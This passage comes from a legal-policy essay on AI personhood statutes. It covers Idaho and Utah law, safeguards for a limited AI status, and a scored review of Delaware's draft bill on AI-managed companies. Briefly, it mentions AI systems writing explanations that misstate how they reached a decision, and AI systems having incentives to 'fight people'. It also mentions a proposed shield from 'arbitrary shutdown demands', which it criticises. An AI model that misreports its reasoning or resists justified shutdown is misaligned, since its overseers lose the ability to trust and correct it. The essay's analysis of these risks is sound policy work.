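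Liebman's argument is close to Kymlicka's about ranking humans above animals, and it also fails to show that a change in attitudes weakens legal protection. The statutes cannot make any human being a non-person. They also leave animal cruelty laws in force, so animals keep the protection they had. Liebman offers no evidence that passing an exclusion statute makes people more prejudiced, and politicians were calling people animals long before 2022.

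Liebman's account of how the laws passed is more damaging. Nichols admitted that nobody was seeking personhood for non-humans in Idaho. The examples she gave colleagues from elsewhere were an orangutan that kept its personhood when it moved to Florida and a planned Texas brothel whose robots were about to get workers' rights. Liebman calls such stories apocryphal. Nichols also said the agriculture industry had brought her the issue because it feared animal personhood would interfere with its business. Courts often say that legislatures should decide who counts as a person, but these debates are poor evidence for that.

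### Embryos, AI and a genetic test

Idaho and Utah also have laws that treat embryos as people. Idaho's definition of murder includes killing a human embryo, and Utah's homicide law covers an unborn child at every stage of development. After reading the debates and contacting both sponsors, Kalantry concluded that legislators in both states use a single genetic test, under which all genetic human beings are persons and nothing else is. Walt Brooks, who sponsored Utah's AI law, told her that "pre-birth entities are persons" and that AI is not a person, however human it may come to seem.

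Kalantry objects that the test cannot explain why both states accept companies as persons. A legislator could reply that human beings are persons by nature, while companies are persons because treating them as such is useful. That would be consistent, but genetics would then no longer settle the question for AI, and the legislator would have to show that AI personhood would not be useful. Kalantry herself argues that AI personhood would not be useful because it would leave victims worse off.

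The rule that only humans are persons does not restrict abortion or fertility treatment, because someone can accept it and still believe that personhood begins at birth. Those restrictions can come from the other half of the genetic test, the rule that all genetic humans are persons, when legislators apply it from conception. Idaho and Utah adopted the genetic idea for embryos before they applied it to AI, so their AI laws did not cause those restrictions. A government can also adopt an embryo law without an AI law. *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026), published in the left-wing magazine Jacobin, reports that Puerto Rico's governor granted legal personality to zygotes, the single cells that fertilisation produces, and warns that this could criminalise miscarriage and medically necessary abortion.

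An exclusion statute might still give prosecutors or anti-abortion lawyers another text to cite if it equated "person" with "human being" without defining "human being". It would add little in Idaho and Utah, where the homicide laws already mention the unborn, but it could matter more in a state without such laws. A test based on being human benefits people with severe cognitive disabilities, however, as it did in the Colorado elephant case.

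## Rules that could keep an AI status from harming people

Legislators could create a limited AI status, with safeguards in the same statute, as an alternative to a blanket ban or an open-ended grant of personhood. The statute would need more than one safeguard because earlier intermediate statuses harmed people in different ways. Most of the available safeguards have a precedent, and the precedents that failed show what the wording has to cover.

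### Keeping people out of the AI category

To keep workers from being reclassified under the status, a statute could limit it to software and machines. The statute could also forbid employers, agencies and courts to judge any human being by the standards set for AI. Delaware's draft, for example, presumes that an AI agent knows every fact it can work out from its training. A lawyer suing a nurse might later argue that anyone who works beside such an agent should know as much as it does, and the nurse could cite the ban in reply.

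Neither rule would help people who work for an AI-managed company with no money, because those workers never held the AI status. To protect them, legislators could follow Canada's law on dependent contractors, which removed the financial reason to relabel employees. If the business that profits from their work shared liability for wages and working conditions, it would gain little by putting an AI-managed company between itself and its staff. No clause in an AI statute can stop a later legislature from creating a cheaper category of human worker.

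### Guardians with nothing to gain

If an AI system had assets or protected interests of its own, someone would have to act as its guardian and exercise its rights. The statute could bar the system's developer, owner and suppliers from that role. It could also require that guardians be paid a fixed fee from a levy on the industry, because the worst guardians of the Osage and of older people in Las Vegas paid themselves out of their wards' money.

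Guardians also need outside review, but a court may not be independent of them. Judges in Oklahoma depended on guardians for re-election. Reviewers of AI guardians should not owe their positions to guardians or developers, and they should publish the guardians' accounts. A safety regulator and a court could jointly choose an AI guardian, as the tribes and a minister do for the Whanganui River.

Even an honest guardian might know too little to tell whether a system was malfunctioning. To find out, the guardian would need the system's logs and training records, and probably help from the developer's engineers. Legislators can avoid this problem by giving the system no assets or claims, because then it needs no guardian.

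### A closed list of powers

A statute could stop a status from growing by listing each power it grants and withholding all others. An AI system that buys supplies might have the power to make purchase contracts up to a fixed value and to own the account used to pay for them, but not to lend money, hold shares or fund a political campaign. The list should name powers rather than purposes, because companies tend to describe purposes very broadly. Only the legislature should be able to add to it.

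The statute should also provide that an AI system, or a company it manages, is not a "person" under any other law unless that law names it. Congress would have to do the same for federal laws.

### Enough money to pay victims

A capital requirement should rise with the harm a business could do, and insurance should cover what its capital cannot. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach proposes a registration system for AI agents with structures that depend on risk. Limited liability would encourage registration, and courts could pierce the corporate veil as a backstop. Because veil-piercing is unpredictable, accident victims would also need compulsory insurance.

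Pooling would deal with owners who split one business into many small companies. Suppose *n* companies run the same AI model, each pays *c* into a common fund, and any of them could cause harm *H*. After a single accident, victims can recover

min(*H*, *nc*)

from the pool, compared with min(*H*, *c*) from one company's separate fund. If a hundred companies each pay in $500,000, the pool can cover a $20 million accident in full. A separate fund would cover 2.5% of it.

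The pool is much less useful if a defect in the model makes every company fail at once. The total harm is then *nH*, the pool still holds *nc*, and victims recover *c*/*H* of their losses, again 2.5%, no matter how many companies join. The developer therefore has to be liable for the rest and needs its own capital or insurance.

American nuclear law has a similar pool. Each reactor operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute. But Congress capped the total, so victims of an accident that exceeded the cap would depend on Congress for further help. A pool can also make careful companies pay for careless ones, unless contributions reflect each company's record. Insurers have little accident data on AI agents to base these amounts on, so early premiums would involve a lot of guesswork.

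### Putting human interests first

A savings clause like the one in the Whanganui statute would preserve people's existing rights. It should apply to every other law too, because Missouri's clause for pregnant women did not stop prosecutors from relying on other statutes. A savings clause cannot settle conflicts that nobody foresaw, so the statute creating the AI status also needs an order of priority. Human life, bodily integrity and liberty could come first, then compensation for people the system has harmed, then the system's interest in continuing to run.

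In an emergency, such as a malfunction in the AI system that runs a city's water pumps, the operator should be able to pause the system immediately and explain the decision to a court afterwards. Alexander and Simon suggest combining a mandatory off-switch with periodic or continual safety reviews.

### Function instead of intelligence

A statute could avoid ranking people against machines by granting the status for doing a particular job, such as making payments for a registered company. Leibo and colleagues suggest that people who contract with an AI system can be given a target they can sanction without settling whether the system is conscious. Legislators could check a draft definition by applying it to people. If some would pass and others fail, the definition measures ability and needs rewriting.

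Legislators can avoid encouraging comparisons between AI and people, for instance by calling the holder of the status a "registered system" rather than an "electronic person". A statute cannot, however, stop companies from advertising their products as smarter than people.

### Registration, expiry dates and copies

To sue over harm caused by an AI agent, victims need to be able to find its owner. In August 2026, AI Frontiers recommended IDs and registration for AI agents so that people could trace harm to whoever is responsible, but noted that the necessary systems were still at an early stage. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which every obligation belongs to a legal person and nobody can register an agent whose ownership is unclear. Each agent has a temporary credential, and the systems that check credentials reject the agent if its credential has expired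 or it has been out of contact with its owner for too long.

This makes expiry the default, so an abandoned agent loses its authority even if officials do not notice a problem. Expiry works only where banks, websites and other businesses check credentials, and an agent could still use a stolen one.

Limits on copies are harder to write because it is unclear what counts as one AI system. A single model may hold thousands of conversations at once, and a developer can make small changes to a copy and call it a new system. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes counting companies instead. Humans would own each company, called an "A-corp," but AI systems would run it. The A-corp would own the computing power those systems need. The paper predicts that the AI systems running an A-corp would share control only with others that have the same goals, and that competition would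 then produce stable companies that respond to the threat of lawsuits.

That prediction comes from theory and has not been tested in practice, but counting companies does give victims someone to sue. It does not stop one owner from creating hundreds of companies. Legislators could address this by limiting the combined assets, risks and political spending of all the AI-run companies under one owner. The owner would then gain much less from creating more companies.

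### Brensing's reversible status

In May 2026, Karsten Brensing of the AGI Rights Project combined several of these ideas in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, which proposes two linked companies. An AI system would run the daily business of an operating company, which could own assets and make contracts. A holding company controlled by a human would own and direct the operating company, could veto its decisions or shut it down, and would bear ultimate legal liability. The AI system would not be a legal person.

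The operating company would report publicly on its activities and finances every quarter, keep tamper-resistant logs of important decisions, and undergo an independent audit every year. Crimes, human rights violations and serious security breaches would trigger immediate suspension. Persistent losses or repeated complaints would lead to a review. After a suspension, the holding company would take direct control. If it dissolved the operating company, it would publish the reasons.

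This is easier to reverse than granting rights to an AI system, because the people in charge could end the arrangement under ordinary company law. Brensing admits that reversal would still have drawbacks once others had signed contracts and acquired property claims. He also lists protection from "arbitrary shutdown demands" as a benefit for companies, but that protection could make them slower to accept a justified demand.

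He rejects the objection that AI persons would shield their makers, saying that the holding company would be liable and that courts could pierce the corporate veil. But the holding company would also have limited liability, and the proposal requires neither minimum capital nor insurance. If both companies ran out of money, victims would have to persuade a court to make an exception to limited liability.

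The rule on profits is a bigger weakness. Half of the net profits would go to research, legal initiatives and political advocacy, including work towards recognising AI systems. The operating company would keep the other half for stability and expanding its capabilities. A successful company would therefore have a growing budget to campaign for a larger AI status. Some of Brensing's eleven criteria for which systems qualify also come close to measuring mental ability, such as whether a system can represent its own limitations or justify its actions.

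Brensing's group is preparing a pilot with a limited company in Cyprus, an EU member state. The group was still developing it in May, so the pilot could not yet show how it would affect customers, creditors or regulators.

### Human control and readable decisions

Hoel and Aguirre, who oppose nearly every legal status for AI, recommend avoiding the slippery slope, building AI that is not conscious, and keeping it under the control of natural persons. They also recommend registering AI systems and making their decisions readable. Legislators who disagree with them about AI status could still adopt most of these recommendations.

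Control by a natural person is a stronger requirement than having an owner on record. If a company owns an AI-managed company through another company, the people at the end of the chain need not be watching the AI. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes an abstract by Shruti Rajagopalan, who finds that non-human legal persons have acted through human officeholders for two thousand years. Her examples include Hindu idols, rivers and the *waqf*, an Islamic charitable endowment. Those officeholders could always be found, questioned and replaced under the law. She concludes that AI personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for enforcing the law.

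Rhee (2026), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, argues that owners should monitor a company's AI manager closely and keep the power to remove it, and that potential liability to outsiders gives them an incentive to do so. Limited liability weakens that incentive. One solution is to make a named person liable for failing to supervise the AI, even where the owners are not liable for the company's debts.

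Readable explanations of an AI system's decisions would help victims prove what went wrong. But the system can write a plausible explanation that does not match how it reached its decision, so investigators would also need records of what information it had and what it did.

### How the Delaware draft scores

The table scores the Delaware General Assembly's draft bill against these safeguards.

| Safeguard | What the draft provides | Met? |
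|---|---|---|
| No human beings in the category | The manager must be software (81-102), but nothing bars courts from applying its standards to people | Partly |
| Independent guardian and outside review | Only the owner can sue in the AIC's name (81-702). Creditors and officials can ask a court to dissolve it (81-601), but the committee's decisions escape court review (8004) | Partly |
| Closed list of powers | Anything "necessary or convenient" for its purpose (81-204), which the owner can change (81-202) | No |
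| Capital scaled to risk | Enough for its business, plus a minimum that officials will set (81-102) | Yes |
| Compulsory insurance | Optional (81-704) | No |
| Pooling across companies with the same model | None | No |
| Developer liability | No special rule; ordinary law applies | No |
| Savings clause | Keeps criminal and consumer protection law (8003), but officials can waive other rules (8006) | Partly |
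| Order of priority | None | No |
| Status based on function | Covers software that acts without routine human supervision (81-102) | Yes |
| Registration | A registration number (8006) and a certificate naming the owner (81-201) | Yes |
| Readable decisions | A signed record of every action (81-301), without reasons, and closed files (8011) | Partly |
| Human control | Applicants must be able to switch off the agent (8005), but no named person has to supervise it | Partly |
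| Expiry date | The Act expires after 36 months unless legislators extend it (Section 5), and they can repeal the chapter on AICs at any time (81-901) | Yes |
| Limits on copies | None | No |

The draft meets four of the fifteen safeguards in full, five in part and six not at all. The gap that matters least is the lack of a rule ranking people's interests above the AI agent's, because the draft gives the agent no interests that could compete with a person's. The gaps that matter most concern money for victims. The insurance clause covers only liability connected with being the AIC's owner. Every AIC would owe Delaware $1,000 a year in tax, and if the company became insolvent, the state would collect that tax before anyone else was paid. The tax is also the main cost of having many AICs, and a hundred of them would cost an owner only $100,000 a year.

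Outside review is also weaker than the committee's membership suggests. The governor or the Secretary of State would appoint six of the ten voting members and could dismiss them at will, and the Secretary would chair the committee. No seat is reserved for consumers or workers, and the closed files would make it hard for outsiders to check the committee's work.

Legislators could fix much of this without abandoning the idea. They could require insurance for harm to outsiders, set capital requirements for all of an owner's AICs together, and replace the open-ended powers with a list of permitted ones.

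### Courts, competing states and renewals

A closed list can limit only the powers that legislators grant. Judges gave corporations constitutional rights that were not in their charters, and an AI-managed company could claim the same rights by the kind of analogy that Ehrett describes. The Future of Life Institute expects AI systems with free speech rights to challenge even rules that require labels on AI-generated content.

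Delaware's draft makes this problem worse because if a court strikes down one provision, the others remain in force. A company could therefore get a safeguard struck down and keep its limited liability. Legislators could instead make the status end if a court strikes down one of the main safeguards. Companies would then have less reason to sue, though a court might object if the law seemed to punish them for asserting a constitutional right.

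Competition between governments is a danger even if every court respects the list. Quinn reports that almost 2.3 million businesses are registered in Delaware. A state with stricter rules on AI companies could lose registrations to a more lenient one. In Fortune (2026), Delaware's Secretary of State and the chief executive of Norm Ai point out that some widely used company forms, such as the public benefit corporation, were controversial at first. They mean this as encouragement, but it also suggests that a badly designed form could spread.

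Argentina may become a competitor. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Milei, the Tech Bros and AI Dreams* reports that President Javier Milei wants to create "non-human corporations" run by AI agents or robots, and considers limited liability "a precondition for their existence". The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that such companies could hire, invest and sue with no human behind them. According to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*, Milei replied that legal recognition would make them easier to regulate. In a text from Argentina's presidency (Presidencia de la Nación), he adds that AI should lead to smaller companies, which would reduce the concentration of power. But smaller companies usually have less money to compensate accident victims.

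Chesterman thinks that if one state gave AI systems legal personality, others would probably recognise it. A government can still protect its residents by regulating AI companies that operate in its territory, wherever they are registered. States already require insurance for cars on their roads, even if the company that owns them is based in another state. But under Delaware's draft, Delaware law would decide whether an AIC's owner must pay its debts, even if the accident happened elsewhere. Compulsory insurance where the harm occurs would therefore protect victims better than a dispute over the owner's liability.

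Expiry dates are the least reliable safeguard once companies depend on the law. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Congress set sixteen surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. It made fourteen permanent in 2006 and repeatedly extended the other two, which lapsed in 2020. AICs would have customers, contracts and lobbyists by the time Delaware's Act was due to expire.

Under the draft's timetable, legislators might also have to vote on extending the Act without the committee's final report. If the last test ran until the sandbox closed, the report would not be due until the Act expired, or up to six months later. Requiring the report a year before the expiry date would solve this. The draft also gives AICs "perpetual duration" unless another Delaware law limits it, but does not explain what would happen to existing companies and claims against them if the Act expired. Courts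 would probably preserve claims that had already arisen, but victims should not have to depend on that.

### Too little status, or too little concern for AI

Some scholars would object that these safeguards make the status too limited to be useful. Salib and Goldstein's proposal and the legal penalties that AI Frontiers discusses both work only if AI systems have something to lose by fighting people. An AI manager that owns nothing, and that its owner can replace at any time, has nothing to lose.

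A-corps offer a partial answer, because AI systems would benefit from a company's resources without having rights of their own. But as long as human owners can dismiss the AI system, it can't count on keeping its access to those resources, including what it earns. Owners who give up the power to dismiss it lose an important means of control.

Control is the better choice for present systems. AI Frontiers itself says that much more work is needed to show when legal incentives would influence an AI system's behaviour. Developers can also train systems to follow the law without offering them property. Small trials could test whether incentives add anything, and if they do, legislators could extend the list of powers.

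The other objection is that a permanent rule putting people first might allow serious cruelty to an AI system, if it could suffer. Brensing argues that wrongly denying moral concern is worse than wrongly granting it, because the suffering could be severe and irreversible, whereas a mistaken grant would mainly waste resources and add regulation. That argument supports welfare protection better than it supports powers to own property or sue, because mistakenly granting those powers could leave people with uncompensated losses and be very hard to undo.

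One response is to avoid creating AI systems that would deserve personhood. *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds* quotes the institute's declaration that AI systems "should not be designed such that they deserve personhood". Hoel and Aguirre recommend non-conscious AI to the same end. This would remove the conflict if it worked, but nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in AI, so a developer could unknowingly create a sentient system.

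The law can put people's interests first and still limit what they may do to an AI system, just as it puts human interests above those of animals but forbids unnecessary cruelty. An AI statute could let people pause a dangerous system at once, but require them to store it rather than delete it when storage is safe. Legislators could also require a regular scientific review of whether AI systems need welfare protection, separate from any decision about their legal powers. If the evidence changed, they could strengthen that protection without letting AI systems own property or run companies.
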